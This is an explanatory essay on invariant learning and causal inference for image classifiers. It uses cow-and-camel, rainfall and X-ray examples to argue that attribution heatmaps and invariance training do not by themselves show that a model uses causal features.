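# Does a model that ignores the background use causal features? Invariant learning and the evidence of attribution maps

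## The claim that a model has learned causal features

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers make one by running a neural network on many labelled photographs and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Most photographs of cows have grass in them and most photographs of camels have sand, so a network can label most of its training photographs correctly from the colour of the ground alone, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this case as a thought experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports much the same problem in real data. Beery and colleagues gathered pictures from twenty camera traps (unattended cameras that photograph passing animals) and found that classifiers trained at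 a handful of locations did poorly at new ones.

Invariant learning is a family of training methods that aim to keep a network from using features that merely accompany the label. Papers about these methods often print heatmaps next to their accuracy figures, with warm colours over the parts of a photograph that mattered to the network's answer. If the warm colours move after the new training, for example from the grass to the cow, the authors often conclude that the network now uses causal features. That conclusion contains several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

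### Features, environments and ordinary training

A feature is any quantity that a program can compute from the image, such as the share of green pixels or a score for how closely an outline resembles a hump. The hump score is an object feature because a hump is part of the animal. The share of green pixels is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label "cow" in the training data but does not describe the cow itself.

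Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and looks for the classifier with the lowest average error. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one country and 90% in the other. Suppose that camels stand on sand just as often as cows stand on grass, and that each country supplies a thousand pictures of each animal. The rule "green ground means cow, beige ground means camel" is then right for 85% of the pooled pictures. ERM does not penalise a classifier for using the ground in this way. Even a network with a good feature for the animal's outline can lower its average error a little further by using the ground where the outline is faint.

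Pooling discards the difference between the countries. An environment is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one country or one hospital (many papers say "domain"). *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife, includes camera-trap pictures from two real environments, the African savanna and the south-western United States, where most of the land is semi-arid desert and pinyon-juniper woodland. A predictor is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. In the imagined pair of countries, a hump is invariant because it means "camel" in both. Green ground is not, because a picture with green ground shows a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% of the time in the other.

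A feature is invariant in this sense if its relation to the label stays the same, even if the feature becomes more or less common. If the second country had twice as many camels, humps would be more common there but would still indicate a camel.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes (also called its parents) and some random noise. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, uses the example of a book pushed across a desk. The book's new position depends on the force of the push and on friction, which nobody knows exactly. The equation runs in only one direction, so a harder push moves the book further, but picking the book up and putting it down elsewhere does not change the force of the push. Picking the book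 up is an intervention, which replaces the equation for one variable with a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Force is a cause of position because intervening on the force changes where the book ends up.

Two variables can also be correlated without either one causing the other. In Cho's vaccination example, a person's underlying health affects both whether they get the vaccine and whether they fall ill, so a plain comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people mixes the effect of the vaccine with the effect of health. Health is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables. Many image papers call the background a confounder, which is confusing because the grass in a photograph doesn't cause the animal to be a cow. A confounder in the cow case could be the region where the photographer worked, which affects both which animals are present and what they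 stand on.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small model in which cause, effect and invariance come apart in numbers:

X₁ ← noise
Y ← X₁ + noise
X₂ ← Y + noise

Y is the quantity to predict, X₁ is its cause and X₂ is its effect. The noise in the first two equations has variance σ², which differs between environments, and the noise in the last has variance 1. Fitting Y to X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in every environment. Fitting Y to X₂ alone gives a slope of about 0.95 where σ² is 10 and about 0.98 where σ² is 20. These slopes are similar, but in a new environment where σ² is 0.1 the slope would be 0.17. The fit to both variables with the least error puts 91% of the weight on X₂ when σ² is 10, and 95% when σ² is 20. So a method that only minimises error will mostly use the effect, although the cause is the variable with the stable relation to Y.

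### The argument from heatmaps

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image for its importance to the model's output. It becomes a heatmap when laid over the image in colour. For a photograph of a bird on a branch, the map might score the bird's body high and the branch low. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for producing these maps.

The usual argument is that, since the researchers trained the model for invariance and its heatmap now highlights the animal, the model uses causal features.

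All three steps appear in *CAMO* (2025), which presents a method for classifying data about disasters and other crises. The training aims for features that do not vary with the domain. A plot of the features then shows a smaller gap between the training domains and the new one than rival methods leave. The paper also offers Grad-CAM maps as evidence. In the strongest rival's maps, the high scores are often on the background, while in CAMO's they are on what the caption calls "causal, semantically relevant areas". The small gap between domains is less direct evidence than it looks, because features can take similar values in both domains without having the same relation to the label, as the case of the extra camels showed.

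*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) interprets Grad-CAM maps similarly, for a method that adjusts a model's predictions after training. With the method, the branches around a snowbird lose their high scores, and a pug's face gains high scores. The paper describes this change as more attention to "core causal features". But people judge the face to be causal and the branches non-causal from their own knowledge of the animals, not from anything in the maps.

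*CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this argument. It describes a method for training image-retrieval networks that is meant to keep background patterns out of the network's representation of the object, and it offers Grad-CAM heatmaps as "visual verification of background isolation". The paper concludes that the method blocks the non-causal path through the background, based on high scores on the object in one set of maps and on water, tree trunks and roads in another.

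### Three claims under one word

"Causal", in passages like these, can stand for any of three claims:

- Background independence: the background does not affect the model's output. This is a claim about the model. One could check it with no knowledge of how the world produces labels, by changing the background and recording the output.
- Invariance: what the model uses has the same relation to the label in every environment. This is a claim about the data, and its truth depends on which environments one counts.
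- Causation: what the model uses is a cause of the label. This is a claim about the world, and it needs some account of how the label comes about.

None of them implies another. It is easiest to see this by taking them two at a time.

A classifier can ignore the background and still lack invariance, because the relation between a feature of the object and the label can also vary across environments. Cho points out that foxes photographed in sub-arctic regions are mostly yellowish, with a white breast and dark feet, while foxes in the Arctic are mostly white. If a classifier recognised foxes only by their yellowish coats, changing the background would not affect its output, and a heatmap would highlight only the fox. But the relation between a yellowish coat and the label "fox" differs between regions, so the classifier would miss white foxes in the Arctic.

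A feature can also be invariant without being causal if the background is equally misleading everywhere. Suppose the cow example is modified so that 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand in both countries. A classifier that uses only the ground is then invariant across the two countries, and no comparison between them could reveal that it ignores the animal. Its output still flips when someone pastes the cow onto a beach.

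A feature can also be invariant without being a cause of the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about whether an image causes its label. One recalls a lecture by the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who described recognising handwritten digits as working back from effect to cause, because the writer has a digit in mind and the strokes result from it. If the strokes have the same relation to the intended digit in every group of writers, a classifier that uses them is invariant, but it relies on an effect of the label. The other student objects that the labels in most image datasets were written by people who had looked at the images, which makes the image a cause of the label. Both students can be right about different labels. The strokes are an effect of the label "7" if it records what the writer meant, and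 a cause of it if it records what an annotator wrote after looking. The network, the image and the heatmap are the same in either case, so the heatmap cannot show whether the features are causes or effects of the label.

A feature can cause the label without being invariant. Suppose that annotators in one country call every horned grazing animal a cow, while annotators in another use the word only for cattle. Both groups go by the animal's outline, so the outline is a cause of the annotation in both countries, but the same outline can lead to different labels. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the expected label, given its direct causes, is the same in every environment. Under that assumption, they state, a predictor is invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. This is the best reason for treating invariance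 as a sign of causation, but it applies to all environments that interventions could produce, and a training set may contain only two. Cho defines as causal any correlation that holds both in training and at test time. Under that definition, "causal" adds nothing to "invariant", and readers who take the word in its ordinary sense will overestimate what the paper has shown.

Background independence does not show that a model uses a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-ray images labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy as a case where the label does not come from the image. Suppose a classifier uses only the tumour's shadow on the X-ray. The rest of the picture has no effect on its output, so background independence holds. But the shadow does not cause the biopsy result. The tumour causes both, which makes it a confounder in the proper sense, and retouching the shadow would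 not change the biopsy result. If the shadow also goes with a positive biopsy equally often in every hospital, invariance holds as well. Training for invariance has then succeeded and the heatmap accurately highlights the shadow, but the model still does not use a cause of the label.

In the opposite case, the background is a cause of the label. *WildIng* lists poor light at night, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animal as difficulties of the American camera-trap pictures. An annotator labelling a dark, half-hidden shape may well use the terrain to choose between two species. Different terrain would then have led to a different label, so the terrain is a cause of the annotation, and a classifier that uses it satisfies causation but violates background independence. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*,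 suggest treating a factor as spurious if intervening on it would not change the label. By that test, terrain that influenced the annotator's choice is not spurious.

The steps of the heatmap argument therefore concern different properties. Training for invariance aims only at invariance across the environments in the training data. A heatmap provides, at most, evidence about background independence. It does not compare environments, and Chang and colleagues found that high scores on the object are only weakly associated with good generalisation. The argument's conclusion is about causation, and neither step supports it without an account of where the labels come from.

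Background independence and invariance are also easy to achieve with a useless model. A classifier that labels every photograph "cow" ignores the background completely, and the relation between its output and the true label is the same in every environment as long as cows make up the same share of each. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a regression that uses no features, which is invariant but predicts poorly.

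Users also don't always want a classifier to ignore the background. Cho describes pictures of birds in a forest, where a horizontal branch near the bottom of the frame often means that a bird is sitting on it. The branch helps a classifier get the answer right when leaves hide most of the animal, even though it isn't part of what makes the animal a bird. The same cue is useless indoors. A user has good reason to keep it if the classifier will only ever be used in that forest, but moving the classifier elsewhere requires evidence of invariance, which a heatmap highlighting the bird cannot provide.

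## Working out how the background is related to the label

Whether grass causes the label "cow" depends on what "grass" and "label" mean. "Grass" can mean the turf in front of the camera or the green pixels in the image, and "label" can mean the animal's species or the word an annotator typed. These choices determine which causal graph describes a dataset, and the graph determines which statistical test a classifier should pass if it ignores the background.

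### Pixels and visual causes

A causal graph needs variables that someone could change one at a time. Pixels are an awkward choice because editing one affects neither its neighbours nor the cow. Arjovsky and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that causation happens between the real-world things the camera captured. For example, a cow flattens the grass it stands on.

Pixels do not cause features such as a hump score either. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) says that pixels make up a feature as atoms make up a table. It must be possible to change a cause at least partly independently of its effect, but nobody can change the hump in a picture without changing some of the pixels.

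Chalupka and colleagues therefore define causes in an image relative to a viewer's behaviour, such as the viewer's answer when asked whether the picture contains the digit 7. A manipulation replaces the image with another and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Two images belong to the same causal class if replacing the original image with either one gives the same probability of the behaviour. The visual cause is the feature that distinguishes the causal classes.

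Chalupka and colleagues' main example uses two hidden coins. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and the behaviour also becomes more likely, independently of the image. If the second lands heads, the image contains a horizontal bar, and the viewer reacts to the bar itself. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well. Drawing a horizontal bar into an image changes the probability of the behaviour, but drawing a vertical one does not, because it does not change how the first coin landed. They call the vertical bar a spurious correlate. They also trained a network to edit such images so that the behaviour would change. Almost 40% of its edits failed at first, but only about 6% failed after twenty rounds of testing the edits and retraining.

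By this definition, green ground is a visual cause of the annotation "cow" if repainting the ground would change what annotators write. Testing this requires an experiment on annotators. The definition applies only when the behaviour comes after the image, so it does not cover a label that was fixed before the photo was taken.

### Labels that come before the image and labels that come after it

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) classifies recognizing handwritten digits as anticausal prediction, or predicting a cause from its effects, because the writer has a digit in mind before making the strokes.

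The direction of causation matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the process that turns causes into effects carries no information about how common each cause is. If the animal causes the image, cows look the same in photographs however many cows there are, but a given blurred outline is more likely to be a cow when cows are more common. If the image causes the label, the rule for getting from image to label should stay the same when the mix of images changes.

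This assumption can be checked using semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data. These inputs should help only if the distribution of inputs carries information about the label. Under the assumption, that happens in anticausal or confounded problems but not in causal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published regression datasets by causal direction and then looked at the results. The error fell on all seven datasets they had judged anticausal (p = 0.016) but usually improved little on the nine they had judged causal (p = 0.65). The sorting relied on their own judgement and the datasets are few, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

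The opposite reading is that the image causes the label, because annotators look at the image before they label it. The student who defends this reading in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues adds that several people often label the same picture, which makes the label nearly a fixed function of the image. If annotators everywhere follow the same practice, the relation between image and label is the same in every environment, and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. Chalupka and colleagues also hold that the image causes the label. They call any standard vision dataset "already causal data" because its labels come from an experimental setting in which people respond to images.

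A network can still use the grass, even if the annotators look only at the animal. If it learns from a limited number of their labels, it can reproduce most of them from the ground. The view also assumes that annotators saw only the image. If they knew which camera trap had taken a picture, their knowledge of the site could influence the label without passing through the image, much like the first coin.

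In a third view, hidden variables affect both the image and the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists this alongside the other two as a hypothesis about digits. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) adopts a similar model, in which the label in the file is a possibly noisy record of a hidden meaning. Correcting a typing error in the label would not change the photograph, but a different animal would have produced a different one. The paper considers this model natural for medical images labelled from a laboratory test, which are similar to the X-rays with biopsy results.

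The first two readings are compatible because they concern different labels. The kind of label a dataset records depends on how people collected it. A zoo that files photographs by enclosure knows the species before anyone looks at a picture, while a camera-trap project usually learns it afterwards. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies language tasks in this way and finds that some datasets mix both directions, for example when translators worked from English to Spanish for some sentence pairs and the reverse for others. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) concludes that semi-supervised learning may be unsuitable for segmentation, the task of tracing the outline of something such as a tumour, because the annotator draws on the image itself and the image therefore comes before the label.

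### Why grass goes with cows

Knowing the causal direction between image and label does not tell us how the background came to be associated with the label. This can happen in at least three ways, and all of them can occur in one dataset.

One way the background can be related to the label is through a common cause, such as the habitat in the region where the photographer worked. In the causal graph, arrows run from habitat to both the ground and the animal. Photographs from a region with a different mix of farms would show a different association between ground and animal, although the animals would look the same.

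Selection can also create an association between the background and the label when the two are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a photographer takes 100 pictures of each animal on each ground, 400 in all. An editor who prefers typical scenes keeps 80 of the cows on grass, 20 of the cows on sand, 20 of the camels on grass and 80 of the camels on sand. In the finished dataset, 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass. In the causal graph, arrows run from the animal and the ground to the editor's decision. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the association between cows and pasture in their own example to selection bias.

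*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) gives evidence of selection in a real collection. The makers of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had people look at candidate pictures and decide which to keep. Shirali and Hardt built a counterpart by searching the captions of a much larger web collection, without looking at the pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new set. The new pictures did not seem harder, since a model that matches images to text did almost equally well on both sets. But they were clearly more varied in almost two-thirds of the classes. A caption contains much less information than a picture, so choosing by caption leaves less room to favour typical scenes. Shirali and Hardt measured how alike whole images are, so their result does not show how much of ImageNet's sameness lies in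 the backgrounds.

In the third route, the context actually helps cause the object to be there. Farmers keep cows where grass grows, so the grass at a spot is part of the reason the animal there is a cow. Painting green pixels into a finished photograph would not change the animal, though it could influence an annotator who uses terrain to identify a dark shape. Features on the object, by contrast, seem to be effects of its presence. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) used a trained detector of causal direction to separate features that cause an object's presence from features caused by it, and found that the latter were consistently related to features on the object itself.

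A background that has no association with the label can also be useful, if the model can use it to subtract noise from another feature. Such a background is called a suppressor.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formally define background independence in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be the ground, and let X(z) be the picture the camera would have taken if the ground had been z and everything else had been the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the ground if changing only the ground would not change its output, that is, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of grounds z and z′, except in a set of cases with probability zero.

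Ordinary datasets don't contain the same moment photographed on two grounds. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what counterfactual invariance implies for data that do exist, provided that someone has recorded the ground in each picture. They work with text, but the reasoning carries over to images. They divide the input into a part that Z does not affect, such as the animal's outline, a part that has no causal link to the label, such as the green of the grass, and a remainder that involves both, such as hooves that show on sand and disappear in grass. A counterfactually invariant classifier uses only the part that Z does not affect. The independence that follows depends on the graph:

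| How the data arose | What counterfactual invariance implies |
|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label gives rise to the image | Among pictures with the same label, the output is independent of the ground |
| Causal: the image gives rise to the label, and a common cause but no selection links ground and label | Over all pictures, the output is independent of the ground |
| Causal, with selection but no common cause, and a purely spurious association | Among pictures with the same label, the output is independent of the ground |

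"Purely spurious" means that, once the ground is known, the part of the image that the ground does not affect contains all the remaining information about the label.

In the anticausal graph, the outline depends on the animal and on incidental factors such as its pose. The ground gives information about the outline across all animals, because sand makes a camel more likely and camels have a different outline from cows, but it gives none among cows alone.

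For the second graph, suppose instead that cows and camels stand on each ground equally often, and that two teams annotate the pictures. One team works in a green region, receives mostly pictures with grass and labels unclear outlines "cow". The other receives mostly pictures with sand and labels unclear outlines "camel". The region is then a common cause of the ground and the label. The same mix of outlines occurs on both grounds, so a classifier that uses only the outline outputs "cow" equally often on both. Among pictures labelled "cow", however, those with grass include more unclear outlines, so the classifier's output differs between grounds, which makes the test within each label the wrong one here.

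### A classifier that ignores the ground and fails a test

Applying the wrong test can do real damage. In a example set of 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels are on grass, and the animal causes the image. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape is right 90% of the time for both animals, whatever they stand on.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows with output "cow" | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
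| Camels with output "cow" | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| All pictures with output "cow" | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

The classifier ignores the ground, but it outputs "cow" for 74% of the pictures with grass and 26% of those with sand. This gap of 48 percentage points arises because cows are more common in the pictures with grass. There is no gap within each label, since the classifier outputs "cow" for 90% of cows and 10% of camels whether they stand on grass or sand.

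Suppose an engineer adds a training penalty on the first gap. The shape-only classifier incurs a large penalty, so training will move away from it and may produce a model that depends on the background instead of ignoring it. A classifier that always outputs "cow" has no gap, but it is right only half the time. A classifier can also close the gap by following the shape in general but changing about a third of its "cow" outputs on grass to "camel", and about a third of its "camel" outputs on sand to "cow". It would then output "cow" for half the pictures on each ground. Its accuracy would drop from 90% to about 67%, and it would recognise 61% of cows on grass but 93% of cows on sand.

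Veitch and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained language models with both kinds of penalty. In one task, the model predicted from a review whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag. This task is anticausal because the kind of product shapes the review. They then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, which should not affect the tag. The penalty computed over all reviews made the model more sensitive to these swaps, while the penalty computed within each label made it less sensitive. In another test, they attached a meaningless marker to common words such as "the". With the within-label penalty, changing the marker altered as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the other penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, at a penalty strength that reduced the model's accuracy.

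Knowing who wrote the label is not enough to choose the test. Suppose that annotators labelled the cows and camels in the table after looking at the photographs. If they almost always identified the animal correctly, their labels can stand in for the animal itself, and the test within each label is still the sensible one. The image does give rise to the label in this case, but the result that would justify the test over all pictures also requires the outline to be statistically independent of the ground, and here habitat affects both. Veitch and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation of their analysis and warn that when it fails, the method discards more information than it needs to.

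A third test compares pictures that received the same output. When the shape-only classifier outputs "cow", it is right for 97% of the pictures with grass (720 of 740) and 69% of those with sand (180 of 260), so it also fails this test, which researchers call calibration across groups. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) study the same three tests with a protected characteristic, such as race, in place of the ground. In their analysis, calibration is the right test when the characteristic and the inputs affect who enters the dataset. They also note that no classifier can pass all three tests except in unusual cases, such as when its accuracy is perfect or the label is equally common in every group.

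The ground should not be treated as an environment. If grass and sand are the two environments, the shape-only classifier is not invariant, because its "cow" outputs are right 97% of the time on grass and 69% of the time on sand. If the environments are two countries, where 80% and 90% of cows stand on grass, its "cow" outputs are right 90% of the time in both, so it counts as invariant. Veitch and colleagues warn against reading Z as a label for the environment. Counterfactual invariance concerns single pictures and makes sense within one environment, whereas methods such as invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation compare several.

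### Why passing the right test is not enough

A classifier can pass the correct independence test and still depend on the background. Suppose that, on both grass and sand, one in ten animals of each kind faces the camera and another one in ten faces away. A new classifier mislabels only the animals that face the camera on grass and those that face away on sand. It is right for 90% of cows and 90% of camels on either ground, so every number in the table stays the same. But moving each animal to the other ground would change the output for one in five.

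Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that this problem is general. In their simplest example, the output depends on the background and a fair coin, and changing either one alone flips it. The output is then statistically independent of the background, even though changing the background always changes the output. They also prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no output would change if the background did.

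Accuracy limits how often swapping grass for sand can change the classifier's output. If cows on grass and cows on sand are otherwise comparable, and the classifier is wrong for 10% of them on each ground, then the output can change for at most 20% of cows, because a cow whose output changes must be misclassified on one of the two grounds. At 99% accuracy on each ground, the limit would be 2%. This limit is useful only if the test set contains enough pictures of both animals on both grounds, and it does not apply to snow or any other ground that the test set lacks.

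Anthis and Veitch reach a more favourable conclusion, showing that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to passing the test that matches the graph. Unlike the other paper, theirs assumes that no causal effects cancel out exactly, which excludes the classifier with the animals facing both ways because it works by exact cancellation. The assumption is reasonable for effects that arise in nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is harder to defend for a network trained with a penalty on the difference between grounds, because the training rewards any cancellation that reduces the difference.

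Exact invariance to the background may also be impossible for any useful classifier of photographs. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that the background does not affect. In a photograph, sand reflects light onto an animal's belly, and bright ground changes the camera's exposure. If every part of the picture depends on the ground to some extent, only a classifier with a constant output is exactly invariant. It is then more useful to ask how often the output changes when the background changes, and by how much. Experiments by Veitch and colleagues suggest that the matching penalty can reduce such changes. They found this by altering texts and recording the predictions, and a low penalty value alone would not have shown it.

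The same kind of direct test exists for medical images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten classifiers for detecting an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each was trained on data with a different level of spurious correlation between the effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers then used an image generator to show each chest from the other view. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no correlation in the training data to 47% with the strongest. On real images, all ten classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance, so ordinary test scores barely reflected this difference. The generated images are estimates based on the assumption that the researchers have recorded every common cause, which they consider unlikely in real data.

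## Inferring causes from relations that stay the same across environments

Showing a classifier a chest from another view tests what it responds to, but not whether the features it uses are causes of the label. A collection of camera-trap photographs, for example, includes no experiment that could settle this. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical procedure that tries to infer direct causes from such data by comparing environments. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models. The way a variable depends on the full set of its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. ICP uses this property in reverse, by searching for sets of variables whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

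### The procedure

ICP needs a label Y, a list of measured variables that might cause it, and data from at least two environments. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty one, test whether Y has the same relation to that subset in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output the variables that belong to every subset kept.

In the linear version, a subset passes if a single regression fits every environment, with the same slopes and the same distribution of errors. Peters and colleagues propose two tests of this. The quicker one fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The empty subset has no predictors, so the test checks whether Y has the same distribution in every environment.

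Suppose that Y is how much the grass in a field grows in a month, X₁ is the rainfall, and X₂ is an estimate of the growth from a satellite. In suitable units, with every quantity measured from its average:

X₁ has variance s
Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Rain makes the grass grow, and the growth affects the satellite reading. In one region rainfall is steady (s = 1), and in another it is erratic (s = 4). An analyst who has plenty of data but does not know the equations would find the following:

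| Variables used | Steady rainfall (s = 1) | Erratic rainfall (s = 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | Fails |
| X₂ | Slope 2/3, error variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, error variance 5/6 | Fails |
| X₁ | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Passes |

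X₂ alone fails because growth varies more in the erratic region. A larger share of the variation in satellite readings there comes from real growth rather than measurement error, so the best prediction follows the reading more closely. The pair passes because the satellite's error is the same in both regions. Rainfall predicts growth and the satellite measures it, each with an error variance of 1, so the best prediction gives them equal weight however much the rainfall varies.

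ICP outputs X₁, the only variable in both surviving sets. An analyst who instead picked the most accurate surviving set would get X₁ and X₂ and wrongly conclude that the satellite reading, X₂, causes growth, even though changing the reading would not affect the grass.

The mistake also affects predictions. In a third region with steady rainfall and an older satellite whose noise has variance 4, the rule that gives each variable half the weight has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, while the error variance using rainfall alone is still 1. If the analyst had had data from this region at the start, the test would have rejected the pair, because the best weights there are 4/5 for rainfall and 1/5 for the satellite.

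### What the guarantee covers

ICP assumes that Y is a fixed linear combination of some set of variables, S\*, plus noise. The noise must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the variables in S\*. The distribution of those variables may change in any way between environments.

Suppose each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, for example 5%. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, everything in ICP's output belongs to S\*. This is because S\* passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α, and if it passes, the intersection of the accepted sets cannot contain anything outside S\*. The guarantee holds however many other sets the analyst tests.

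Peters and colleagues deliberately left the word "causality" out of the assumption. In the example, rainfall and the satellite reading together satisfy it just as well as rainfall alone, so a variable in an invariant set need not be a cause. A separate result connects the assumption to causes. The direct causes of Y satisfy it if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and if the noise in Y is independent of the variables that causally precede Y.

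ICP avoids this error by being cautious, but as a result it often outputs nothing. If the two regions differ only in their satellites, growth has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. *Learning Causal Structures Using Regression Invariance* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2017) describes another way this can happen, in a chain of three variables. Suppose that rain affects growth only through soil moisture, and that only rainfall varies between regions. Rainfall alone passes and so does soil moisture alone, but the two sets have no variable in common. When the output is empty, the data do not support a conclusion, and Y may still have causes among the variables.

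Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 American school pupils to study what causes someone to complete a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college from those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect in all of these sets. There was no experiment to check this result against.

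Their study of yeast did have one. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. When the researchers tested a gene as a cause, they held back the strain that lacked it. ICP selected only eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check. In six of the eight, deleting the supposed cause moved the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range, which happened for about 9% of pairs overall. The best rival method got two out of eight. When the researchers relaxed their requirement on how well the model had to fit, ICP selected 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of pairs, and the deletions do not distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

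### Effects of the label in a photograph

When the animal gives rise to the image, an object feature plays the same role as the satellite reading. In the earlier example of two countries with equal numbers of cows and camels, the shape-only classifier's "cow" outputs were right 90% of the time in both, so the outline passes the invariance test. But the share of cows is also the same in both countries, so the empty set passes too and ICP selects no features. This is correct, since nothing in the picture caused the animal to be a cow.

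If 80% of the animals in a second environment are cows, the empty set fails the invariance test. The outline fails too, because a cow-like outline there belongs to a cow 97% of the time. Two camera traps will rarely photograph exactly the same mix of species, and a change in the mix acts as an intervention on the label. The link between causes and invariance holds only when there is no such intervention.

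The procedure makes more sense for labels that annotators assigned after looking at the pictures. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) and *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) both illustrate the search for causes with cows and camels and treat the animal's shape as the causal feature. Shape can be a cause of an annotator's label but not of a label that records the species itself.

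### What breaks the inference

If the environments vary too little, the wrong sets can pass the invariance test. The satellite reading passed as part of a pair because nothing disturbed the satellite. Too little data has a similar effect, since a weak test fails to reject sets that are not invariant. For ICP, additional sets that wrongly pass can only shrink the output. They do more harm to methods that look for the largest or most predictive invariant set. As Gu and colleagues explain, these methods may keep an effect of the label unless the environments disturb it enough.

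Interventions on the label cause a different problem. If farmers in the second region water some of their fields, the variance of the noise in growth might rise from 1 to 2. The slope on rainfall is still 1, but the errors no longer have the same variance, so the true cause fails the invariance test, as does every other set in this example. The same would happen in the model by Arjovsky and colleagues in which the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. For images, a hospital that adopts a stricter definition of a disease changes how labels are assigned. If such changes are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set that is invariant in all but a few environments.

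Ghassami and colleagues compare only regression slopes, so their method allows the label's noise to change across environments. Regressing an effect on its cause gives the same slope in every environment, whereas regressing the cause on the effect usually gives a slope that changes. They must assume that the two noise variances do not change by the same factor, but these variances do so in the model by Arjovsky and colleagues. In that model, the slope of Y on X₁ is always 1 and the slope of X₁ on Y is always 1/2, so we cannot tell from these two slopes which variable is the cause.

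Hidden confounders can also make ICP reject a true cause. Suppose that warm months bring more rain and also make grass grow faster, and that nobody recorded the temperature. Let warmth have variance 1, let rainfall be warmth plus independent variation of variance s, and let growth be rainfall plus warmth plus noise of variance 1. The slope of growth on rainfall is then 1 + 1/(1 + s), which is 1.5 in the steady region (s = 1) and 1.2 in the erratic one (s = 4). Because the slopes differ, ICP rejects rainfall, even though an extra unit of rain adds exactly one unit of growth in both regions.

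Peters and colleagues describe a more general test that allows for such confounders. It searches for any coefficient that leaves a remainder with the same distribution in every environment, instead of using the regression slope. Here the coefficient 1 works, because growth minus rainfall is warmth plus noise, which has variance 2 in both regions. The search requires a great deal of computation when there are many variables.

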